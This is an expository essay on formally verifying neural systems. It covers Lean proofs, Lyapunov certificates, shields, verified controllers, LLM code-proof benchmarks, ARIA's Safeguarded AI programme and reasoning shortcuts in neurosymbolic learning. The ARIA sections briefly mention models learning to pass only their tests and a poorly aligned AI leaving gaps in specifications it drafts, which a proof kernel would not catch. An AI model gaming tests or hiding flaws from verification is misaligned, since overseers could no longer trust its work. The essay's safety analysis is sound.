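A shared library would reduce the work, since people would only need to formalise each earlier theorem once. In Tau Ceti, a project to build such a library, AI systems write all the mathematics while people direct and review the plans.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many. A formal version of the claim that there are could say that for every whole number $n$ there is a $p$ such that

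$$p > n \;\text{ and }\; p \text{ and } p+2 \text{ are both prime}.$$

Suppose somebody writes "if … then" by mistake:

$$\text{if } p > n \text{, then } p \text{ and } p+2 \text{ are both prime}.$$

Now $p = 0$ works for every $n$, because 0 is never greater than $n$ and so the condition never applies. A network could prove this true theorem in one line, and the kernel would rightly accept the proof, but the theorem isn't about twin primes.

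A reader therefore has to check the statement and every definition it uses, but not the proof. This is usually much less to read than the proof, although new mathematics may need pages of new definitions, any of which can be subtly wrong.

The reader also has to check which axioms the proof relies on. Lean lets authors add new axioms, and a proof from contradictory axioms can establish anything. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. Another shortcut trusts the result of compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean can list all of these for any theorem, so this check is easy to automate. Comparing a formal statement with what people meant is much harder to automate, because what they meant exists only in words.

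### Networks that learn their own certificates

In control engineering, the evidence can be a function. Suppose a controller should bring a system to a target state, written as 0, and let $G(s) = F(s, N(s))$ be the state that follows $s$ once the controller has acted. A Lyapunov function $V$ is a continuous function that gives every state a number, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. On a region around the target it must satisfy

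$$V(0)=0, \qquad V(s) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; V(G(s)) < V(s) \;\text{ for every other } s.$$

If the region consists of all states where $V$ is at most some limit, it is an invariant, because $V$ only goes down and so the system can never leave. If the region is also bounded and $G$ is continuous, the state converges to the target.

For a small example, let the state be two numbers, $x$ and $v$, and let each step replace $x$ by $0.5x+v$ and $v$ by $0.5v$. A program looks for a function of the form $V = x^2 + kv^2$:

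1. It tries $k=1$. From the state (1, 1) the system moves to (1.5, 0.5), and $V$ rises from 2 to 2.5. At this state, $V$ falls only if $k$ is above about 1.67.
2. It tries $k=1.7$. The state (1, 1) is no longer a problem, but from (2, 3) the system moves to (4, 1.5) and $V$ rises from 19.3 to about 19.8. This counterexample rules out every $k$ up to 16/9, or about 1.78.
3. It tries $k=4$, and the search for a counterexample fails.

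For $k=4$ the proof takes one line. The decrease in $V$ at each step is

$$V(s)-V(G(s)) = \tfrac34 x^2 - xv + 2v^2 = \tfrac34\left(x-\tfrac23v\right)^2+\tfrac53v^2,$$

which is positive unless $x$ and $v$ are both 0.

For more complicated systems nobody knows what form $V$ should take, so a network represents it. Training adjusts the network's weights until the conditions hold at a sample of states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a violation, and any counterexample joins the sample for the next round of training. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) describe such a loop in *Formal synthesis of Lyapunov neural networks*. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, calls functions of this kind "neural certificates" and recommends them for systems where people could not write one by hand.

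This checker is more complex than a multiplication, because it has to prove an inequality about the certificate network, or about the certificate and the controller together if the controller is also a network. The proof therefore depends on particular weights, which the verifier has to analyse. The method replaces a hard question about a system's behaviour over unlimited time with an easier one about a single step.

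Verification limits the size of the system. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, trained controllers and certificates together and verified them with α,β-CROWN. One of their systems was a two-rotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its state has six numbers (two for position, one for tilt and three for their rates of change). The networks in the 2026 verification competition's benchmark on invariants still had at most six inputs. Every such theorem also assumes that the formula for $F$ is right.

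### Shields

A checker for a controller can't return "no answer", because a moving car, for example, keeps moving even without a command. A shield is a checker that lets the network's action through if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with a fallback.

Let $J$ be a set of states that contains no unsafe ones, and suppose that from every state in $J$ a backup action $b(s)$ leads back into $J$. The shield uses

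$$a_t = \begin{cases} N(s_t) & \text{if } F(s_t, N(s_t)) \in J,\\ b(s_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the system starts in $J$, both choices keep it there, so by induction it never leaves, whatever the weights of $N$.

Suppose a car is 50 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so at speed $v$ it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, which is 40 metres at its current speed. $J$ contains the states in which the car can still stop in time, and the controller chooses an acceleration every half second. If the network chooses to speed up by 2 metres per second every second, then half a second later the car would be 39.75 metres from the wall at 21 metres per second and would need 44.1 metres to stop, so the shield brakes instead. The shield would have allowed the network to hold its speed, because half a second later the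 car would still have exactly the 40 metres it needs to stop.

The guarantee assumes that the brakes can slow the car by at least 5 metres per second squared. On a wet road where they manage only 4, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 50 metres. The shield would let the car get as close as 40 metres to the wall at that speed, and the car would then hit the wall.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) built shields automatically from a safety requirement written in temporal logic and a simplified model of the surroundings. It also used the shields in training, when networks try out many bad actions. One version of the shield gives the network a list of safe actions in advance, and the other corrects the network's choice afterwards. The idea still appears in recent work such as Ammann's 2026 thesis, which describes systems made up of a main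 controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour.

### Proving that a shield would never act

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use the same kind of safety condition to verify the network itself. Their paper, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, starts from a control envelope, a formula that specifies which actions are safe in which states. They use envelopes already proved safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine a computer's discrete decisions with continuous motion. They then prove that the network's choice satisfies the formula in every state of the invariant, so the network keeps the system safe for unlimited time without a shield.

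The envelopes contain terms such as the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore break each question into linear ones, which they pass to an ordinary verifier. When the linear approximation gives a possible counterexample, they use exact reasoning to check whether it is real. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

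Each theorem comes with its own physical model:

- For cruise control, a car follows another in a single lane. The car in front keeps a constant speed, and the network chooses the following car's acceleration within fixed limits.
- For vertical collision avoidance, two aircraft approach each other at a constant horizontal speed, and networks advise one of them to climb or descend.

In the aircraft study, Teuber and colleagues proved that the networks were safe in some scenarios for flights of any length. In others the networks were unsafe, and the method listed all the regions of states where their advice broke the envelope's conditions. Unlike Bak and Tran's proof for ACAS Xu, this proof does not require rounding the networks' inputs. The cruise-control theorem does not cover a car in front that brakes suddenly, just as Bak and Tran's proof did not cover an intruder that turns.

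### Programs that come with proofs

The same arrangement suits software, because a language model can write both a program and its proof. If proofs took little human labour, this would remove the main practical objection to premise 3, which is the amount of labour a proof like seL4's takes.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications in *A benchmark for vericoding* and had off-the-shelf language models write code that a verifier would accept as meeting them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The tasks differ between languages, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but Dafny automatically finds many proof steps that a Lean author has to supply. On an older Dafny test, in which models add missing annotations such as loop invariants to finished programs, the best score had risen from 68%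 to 96% in about a year.

Another 2025 benchmark, *VERINA* by Ye, Yan and colleagues, tested models separately on writing code, specifications and proofs for 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4%, a sound and complete specification for 51.0% and a successful proof for only 3.6%. Bad proofs waste time but are otherwise harmless, because Lean rejects them. Bad specifications are more worrying, because a verifier can't detect them. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

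These scores no longer reflect what AI systems can prove. By 2026 Axiom Prover led a public leaderboard of difficult formalisation problems in Lean with 264 solutions, and OpenAI's model was formalising new research. These results are in mathematics, however, and large programs have other difficulties, such as hardware and requirements that keep changing.

Ammann argues that AI systems now write software far faster than anyone can verify it. Her example is Claude Opus 4.6, which rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job estimated to take people 2 to 17 weeks. That is nearly twice as much code as seL4 contains, and it came without a proof.

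### ARIA changes direction

The British research agency ARIA funds the largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, who was lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed it. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA had set aside £18 million for one organisation to develop the machine learning this required.

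In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that strand. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the needed abilities anyway, so a dedicated team was worth much less. He also expected the companies to train their models on the programme's tools. A model that has to pass a set of tests can learn to satisfy only those tests, but a proof has to cover every case, so a proof-checking kernel is much harder to cheat.

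Ammann's second thesis for the programme, written in May 2026, moves the £18 million to an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to write models, specifications and proofs. She also argues for the change on political grounds, saying that international agreement to require gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She cites an American military research programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

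According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams can now apply to build security software whose main properties have machine-checked proofs. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks the results. The attacks are sensible because they can expose a wrong assumption or a missing requirement that no proof checker would detect.

Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore aims to help people review these, for instance by showing them unusual cases that a specification allows. She lists as an open question how much AI systems can contribute if they turn out to be poorly aligned and unreliable. The soundness theorem means that an unreliable AI system can't get a false proof past the kernel. But if the same system also drafts the specification, it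 could leave a gap there that the kernel would not detect.

### Tasks without a checker

Some tasks, such as giving honest advice, have no specification to check against, so a checker can cover only part of the job. For example, a program can confirm that every quotation in a summary appears in the original document, but not that the summary is fair.

Other tasks have a precise specification but no quick check. "This is the best move in this chess position" has an exact meaning, but nobody knows a short proof of it for most positions. A claim that something never happens, such as "no prompt causes a leak", may have no short proof in any format, as Feng and Stiller's result suggests.

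In some cases, the evidence a checker needs arrives too late. A patient's recovery would show whether a treatment was right, but the checker has to accept or reject the treatment before the patient takes it.

The checker may also need a network, as in the automatic braking example. If the car's shield gets the distance to the wall from a network that reads camera images, an error in that distance can make the shield approve a fatal action. Radar would measure the distance to a wall without a network, but no sensor directly measures whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road.

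### Does the network support the property?

The argument's conclusion was that a neural component cannot support a provable general property. Whether a checker refutes this depends on what "support" means. The complete system includes a network and has a provable property. But the theorem about the shielded car would still hold if the network's weights were random, so the network contributes nothing to the proof. The shield only prevents the network from breaking the property.

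The proof of the cruise-control theorem by Teuber and colleagues would almost certainly fail if the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones. The property therefore depends on the trained network, which makes the theorem a counterexample to the conclusion, though for a small network with a few numerical inputs.

The difference may not matter to somebody who only wants the car not to hit the wall. It matters more for behaviour the specification leaves out. A shielded network can brake for no reason or drive to the wrong town, and the theorem still holds. The difference also matters for performance, because if the shield keeps overruling a bad network, the backup controller drives the car most of the time.

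OpenAI's model produced formal proofs of many new mathematical results. Lean's kernel guarantees that these proofs are valid, but finding them depended on the model's training, because a network with random weights would prove almost nothing with the same kernel. Safety engineers in the 1990s used networks for advice but not for decisions, and a network behind a checker has much the same role. But a program now reviews the advice, so people don't have to spend time on the network's bad suggestions, even if there are thousands of them.

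## When a network supplies the symbols that a logic reasons over

A checker reads both the problem and the network's answer, so it can catch the network's mistakes. In many other systems, the network turns an image or a sentence into symbols, and a symbolic program draws conclusions from those symbols without reading the original input. The shielded car that gets its distance to the wall from camera images is one example. Researchers use the term "neurosymbolic system" for any combination of a network with explicit symbols, rules or logic.

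### Adding two handwritten digits

DeepProbLog is a programming language for such systems. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, introduce it with a program that adds two handwritten digits. A network looks at one image at a time and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The program has a single rule:

```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B.
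```

It means that images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit A, Y shows the digit B, and Z is A + B. If $p_a$ is the network's probability that the first image shows $a$, and $q_b$ its probability that the second shows $b$, the logic computes

$$P(z) = \sum_{a+b=z} p_a\,q_b.$$

Suppose the first image shows a 0 and the second shows a 1. The network gives the first image a 0.8 probability of being a 0 and a 0.1 probability of being a 1. For the second image, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. The two digits add up to 1 only if they are 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, so the probability of that sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.

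Each training example is a pair of images labelled only with the sum of their digits. The error for an example is $-\log P(z)$, where $z$ is the correct sum. Here a small increase in $p_0$ raises $P(1)$ by 0.6 times as much, while the same increase in $p_1$ raises it by 0.2 times as much. DeepProbLog calculates these rates from the rule and passes them back to the network, where ordinary training uses them to work out how to change each weight. The reading "0 and 1" accounts for 0.48 of the 0.50 in $P(1)$, or 96%, so training pushes the network towards a 96% probability that the first image is a 0. This feedback strengthens whichever reading is already most probable, which would be a wrong one if the network had started with a different bias.

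With 30,000 training pairs, the system got 97.2% of new sums right, compared with 93.5% for a network trained to output the sum directly. With 300 pairs, the system got 67% right and the network got 24%. Manhaeve and colleagues also put the system's trained network into a program that adds two-digit numbers, which got 93.4% of sums right without further training.

### What the theorem covers

Let $c$ be the symbols that the network outputs for an input, and $K$ the rules. If the logic is implemented correctly, its answer follows from $c$ and $K$. This holds for any network weights, because the proof concerns only the logic. For example, if the task is to add two digits and the network outputs a 2 and a 3 with certainty, the system will answer 5. That answer is guaranteed to be true only if the rules are true and the images show a 2 and a 3.

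When the network is uncertain, the theorem is about probabilities. The logic correctly calculates the probability of each sum from the network's outputs, but if the network assigns a probability of 0.99 to readings that are wrong half the time, the calculated probabilities will be misleading too.

The theorem holds for numbers of any length, but the chance that its assumption is true falls with every digit. If the network reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of reading $n$ digits correctly is $0.99^n$. That is about 98% for two digits and 37% for a hundred. The published results fit this pattern. An accuracy of 97.2% on pairs suggests about 98.6% per digit, which predicts 94.5% for the four digits in a pair of two-digit numbers, close to the measured 93.4%. (Two misread digits can also cancel and leave the sum correct.)

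Errors need not be independent, since someone who writes one 7 like a 1 will probably write the next 7 that way too. A network that misreads 1% of digits could read all hundred digits correctly in 99% of calculations, if the errors all fall in the same 1% of calculations, or in none, if every calculation contains exactly one error.

A statistical bound can support the assumption. The earlier bound of about 0.03%, for ten thousand tests without a failure, would mean that at most 3% of hundred-digit calculations contain a misread digit, however the errors are distributed. The proof would guarantee that the rest of the answers are correct. But these tests require a label for each digit, and the training data contained only sums.

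### Correct sums from wrong digits

Suppose the training data show only that a 2 and a 3 add up to 5. A network that reads every 2 as a 1 and every 3 as a 4 fits these data perfectly, because 1 + 4 is also 5. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The system gives correct answers that obey the rules, but its symbols don't mean what their names suggest, and checking the answers against the rules doesn't reveal the mistake.

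*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer example in which the network also learns that a 4 and a 5 add up to 9. Six pairs of digits add up to 5 and ten add up to 9, so 60 readings of the four digits fit both sums, and 59 of them are wrong.

More data would fix this example, but it doesn't always help. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop if its camera shows a red light or a pedestrian. A network that reports "red light" for every pedestrian makes the car stop exactly when it should, even if the training data include every combination of lights and pedestrians. But if somebody reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians in an emergency either. The fault also makes the car's explanations wrong, since it reports that it stopped for a light that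 isn't there.

Manhaeve and colleagues had already run into such shortcuts in 2019. In one experiment, they gave the system three images and no information about the digits except that the third was the sum of the first two. The network soon classified every image as 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. An extra training term that rewarded variety in its answers prevented this, but only when the term had enough weight.

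Another experiment used pictures of two coins, labelled "same" or "different". Swapping heads with tails on both coins leaves these labels unchanged, and so does swapping which network reads which coin. Without further labels, the networks learned the intended reading in 11 of 100 runs, another that fitted equally well in 33, and neither in 56. When ten examples were also labelled with the side of one coin, the networks learned the intended reading in 92 runs.

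Later work found the problem outside digit and coin tasks too. Marconato and colleagues report that systems trained on real dashcam images can confuse pedestrians with red lights while still making accurate decisions that obey the traffic rules.

### When the labels determine the symbols

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave the first systematic analysis of shortcuts, which includes a way to count them. Let $g$ be the true symbols for an input and $\beta(g)$ the label that the rules derive from them. A rereading $\alpha$ replaces each combination of true symbols with the combination that the network reports. The number of shortcuts is

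$$\#\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} - 1,$$

where the 1 stands for the correct reading.

The number of shortcuts can be very large. For example, if a car may go only when the light is green, no light is red and no pedestrian is present, these three yes-or-no symbols have eight combinations, and seven of them mean "stop". The network can output any of the seven in place of any other without changing the decision, which gives $7^7 - 1 = 823{,}542$ shortcuts.

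For the four digits, extra labels or examples reduce the number of readings that fit:

| What the training data contain | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 |
| Also which digit of each pair is larger | 15 |
| Also the product of each pair, but not which is larger | 4 |
| Both the product and which is larger | 1 |
| Only sums, but also 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues write that sums and products together leave only the correct reading. But with just these two pairs, a network could still swap 4 with 5 or 2 with 3, because order doesn't affect a sum or a product.

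The design of the network also affects how many shortcuts are possible. Suppose the label is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads both bits together has 15 possible shortcuts, even if the training data contain all four combinations. If it must read each bit separately and in the same way, the only remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1 everywhere. When the label is the sum of digits shown in separate images, the same restriction can remove every shortcut. A pair of equal digits $d$ has the sum $2d$, which is different for each $d$, so if the training data include all ten such pairs, each digit has only one possible reading.

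If the count is zero, Marconato and colleagues show that any DeepProbLog network that fits the labels perfectly must report the intended symbols. The theorem assumes that each input determines its symbols and that the symbols determine the label. It also requires a perfect fit over the entire distribution of inputs, which no finite training set can guarantee. A 2023 result by Wang and colleagues covers networks that make some mistakes, provided they read each item separately. For sums of two digits, the error on digits is then at most on the order of the square root of the error on sums, so a network that gets 1% of sums wrong may still get something like 10% of digits wrong.

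Software can check a task for shortcuts before anyone trains a network, and one tool estimates how many there are. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as a swap of 1 and 2 that leaves every constraint satisfied. It also offers a sound procedure for proving that the constraints allow only the intended reading. Checking only for swaps of two values isn't enough, because a more complicated rearrangement may still satisfy the constraints.

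### Remedies and warnings

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols themselves, as with the coins. Labelling takes a lot of work, and in the worst case people would have to label every combination, because a flexible network could fit the labelled combinations and misread the rest. In 2025 Andolfi and Giunchiglia reduced this work by giving the network a few labelled examples of each symbol and having it classify new inputs by their similarity to these examples. If the inputs for each symbol form a separate cluster, this removes as many shortcuts as full labelling.

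Methods that don't use labels take less work, but each leaves some shortcuts in place. For example, developers can require that a second network be able to redraw the image from the symbols. This prevents the first network from reading both 2 and 5 as 4, because the second network would then receive the same symbol for both digits. But a network that consistently swaps 2 and 5 passes this test. Redrawing is also impractical for street scenes, where the symbols leave out most of the picture.

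Where shortcuts remain, the system can still warn people about them. A method called bears trains five to ten networks and encourages them to find different shortcuts. In the driving example, the networks would agree about green lights but disagree about pedestrians and red lights, so their average would be highly uncertain for the unreliable symbols. People can then label those symbols first. NeSyDM (2026) does the same with a single network, and its uncertainty estimates were at least as good as those of bears in its developers' experiments. Agreement between networks doesn't prove that a symbol is reliable, because they may all have found the same shortcut. Marconato and colleagues still list finding an effective remedy that needs little labelling as an open problem.

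### Verifying the network and the logic together

DeepProbLog turns its rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications, so a verifier can carry bounds through the network and then through the logic. Suppose it proves that, for all small changes to two images, the network gives the first a probability of at least 0.9 of being a 0 and the second at least 0.8 of being a 1. The probability that the digits add up to 1 is then at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. All other sums together have a probability of at most 0.28, so the system's answer can't change.

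Such bounds lose precision in the logic just as they do in a network. Suppose the first image is either a 0 or a 1, with probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$, and $p_0$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The second image is equally likely to be either. The probability that they add up to 1 is exactly 0.5 whatever $p_0$ is, because $p_0$ and $p_1$ add up to 1. Interval arithmetic ignores that relation and gives a range from 0.4 to 0.6.

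The digit network has roughly 44,000 weights, far fewer than many image networks that α,β-CROWN can handle. The rules may be the harder part, because in the worst case an exact calculation has to add up exponentially many combinations of symbols. Manhaeve and colleagues needed 0.01 seconds on average to prepare the circuit for a sum of two digits, but 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game with four visible cards and one hidden one. These times are for ordinary use, without verification.

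A different kind of joint verification uses a network to write the specification. Nobody has a formula for a pedestrian, but a trained detector $G$ can stand in for one:

$$\text{if } G(x) = \text{pedestrian}, \text{ then } N(x) = \text{stop}, \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

Both sides are now mathematical functions, so a verifier can look for an image that violates the statement. Marconato and colleagues cite five works on verification with learned symbols, the latest by Manginas and colleagues in 2025. They warn that a badly trained detector changes the meaning of the property. A proof would then show only that the car stops for whatever $G$ classifies as a pedestrian. If $G$ is also the car's own detector, the theorem follows from the traffic rule alone and provides no evidence that the car can detect pedestrians. An independently trained detector makes a better specification, although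 it may miss the same pedestrians as the car's detector.

### Would larger networks be enough?

Belle and Marcus (2026) argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that purely neural systems have limitations that more data and computing power may never fix. One is a lack of guarantees, because a network calculates probabilities for possible outputs, and some of those outputs may violate a safety-critical constraint. They find it hard to see how anything except a neurosymbolic approach could deal rigorously with correctness.

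Belle and Marcus also argue that language models reason unreliably, citing studies published up to 2025. That evidence is already dated, given the mathematics that OpenAI's models have produced since. Their argument about guarantees is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how well networks reason. But it supports less than they want it to, because rules can guarantee that a system's outputs are consistent with its symbols, not that the symbols are right. They partly concede this when they note that networks may learn something other than the intended properties, and they call neurosymbolic AI necessary but not sufficient.

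Belle's *On the relevance of logic for AI* quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2020 that deep learning would "be able to do everything". Hinton has also pointed out that crows solve puzzles without manipulating strings of symbols. An earlier version of the article quotes Yann LeCun, another pioneer, who finds logic hard to reconcile with training by small adjustments. Belle answers that probabilistic logic allows such adjustments, and DeepProbLog shows that it does, at least for small programs.

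Hinton's claim is about what networks can do, and a network could do everything without anybody being able to prove anything about it. People who expect larger networks to suffice still have a good reply to the argument about guarantees, because the theorem about the digit adder assumes correct reading, and better networks make that assumption more likely to hold. If a larger network misreads one digit in 10,000 where the old one misread one in 100, the chance of reading a hundred digits correctly rises from 37% to 99%, which no improvement to the rules could achieve. But if the network also does the adding, people have to test its arithmetic as well as its reading, for every length of number they care about, while the symbolic adder's arithmetic needs no such tests.

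The two sides may end up building similar systems. Belle and Marcus call a language model neurosymbolic if it uses a code interpreter or a logic solver, and larger models can use these tools too. In these systems, the language model supplies the symbols. Suppose a question says that Bob has five apples, which is three fewer than Ann has. If the model writes Ann's total as 5 − 3, the solver will correctly calculate 2, but the right answer is 8. A person can notice the mistake in that formula before anybody relies on the answer, but nobody can check the symbols that quickly in a car that processes thirty camera images a second.
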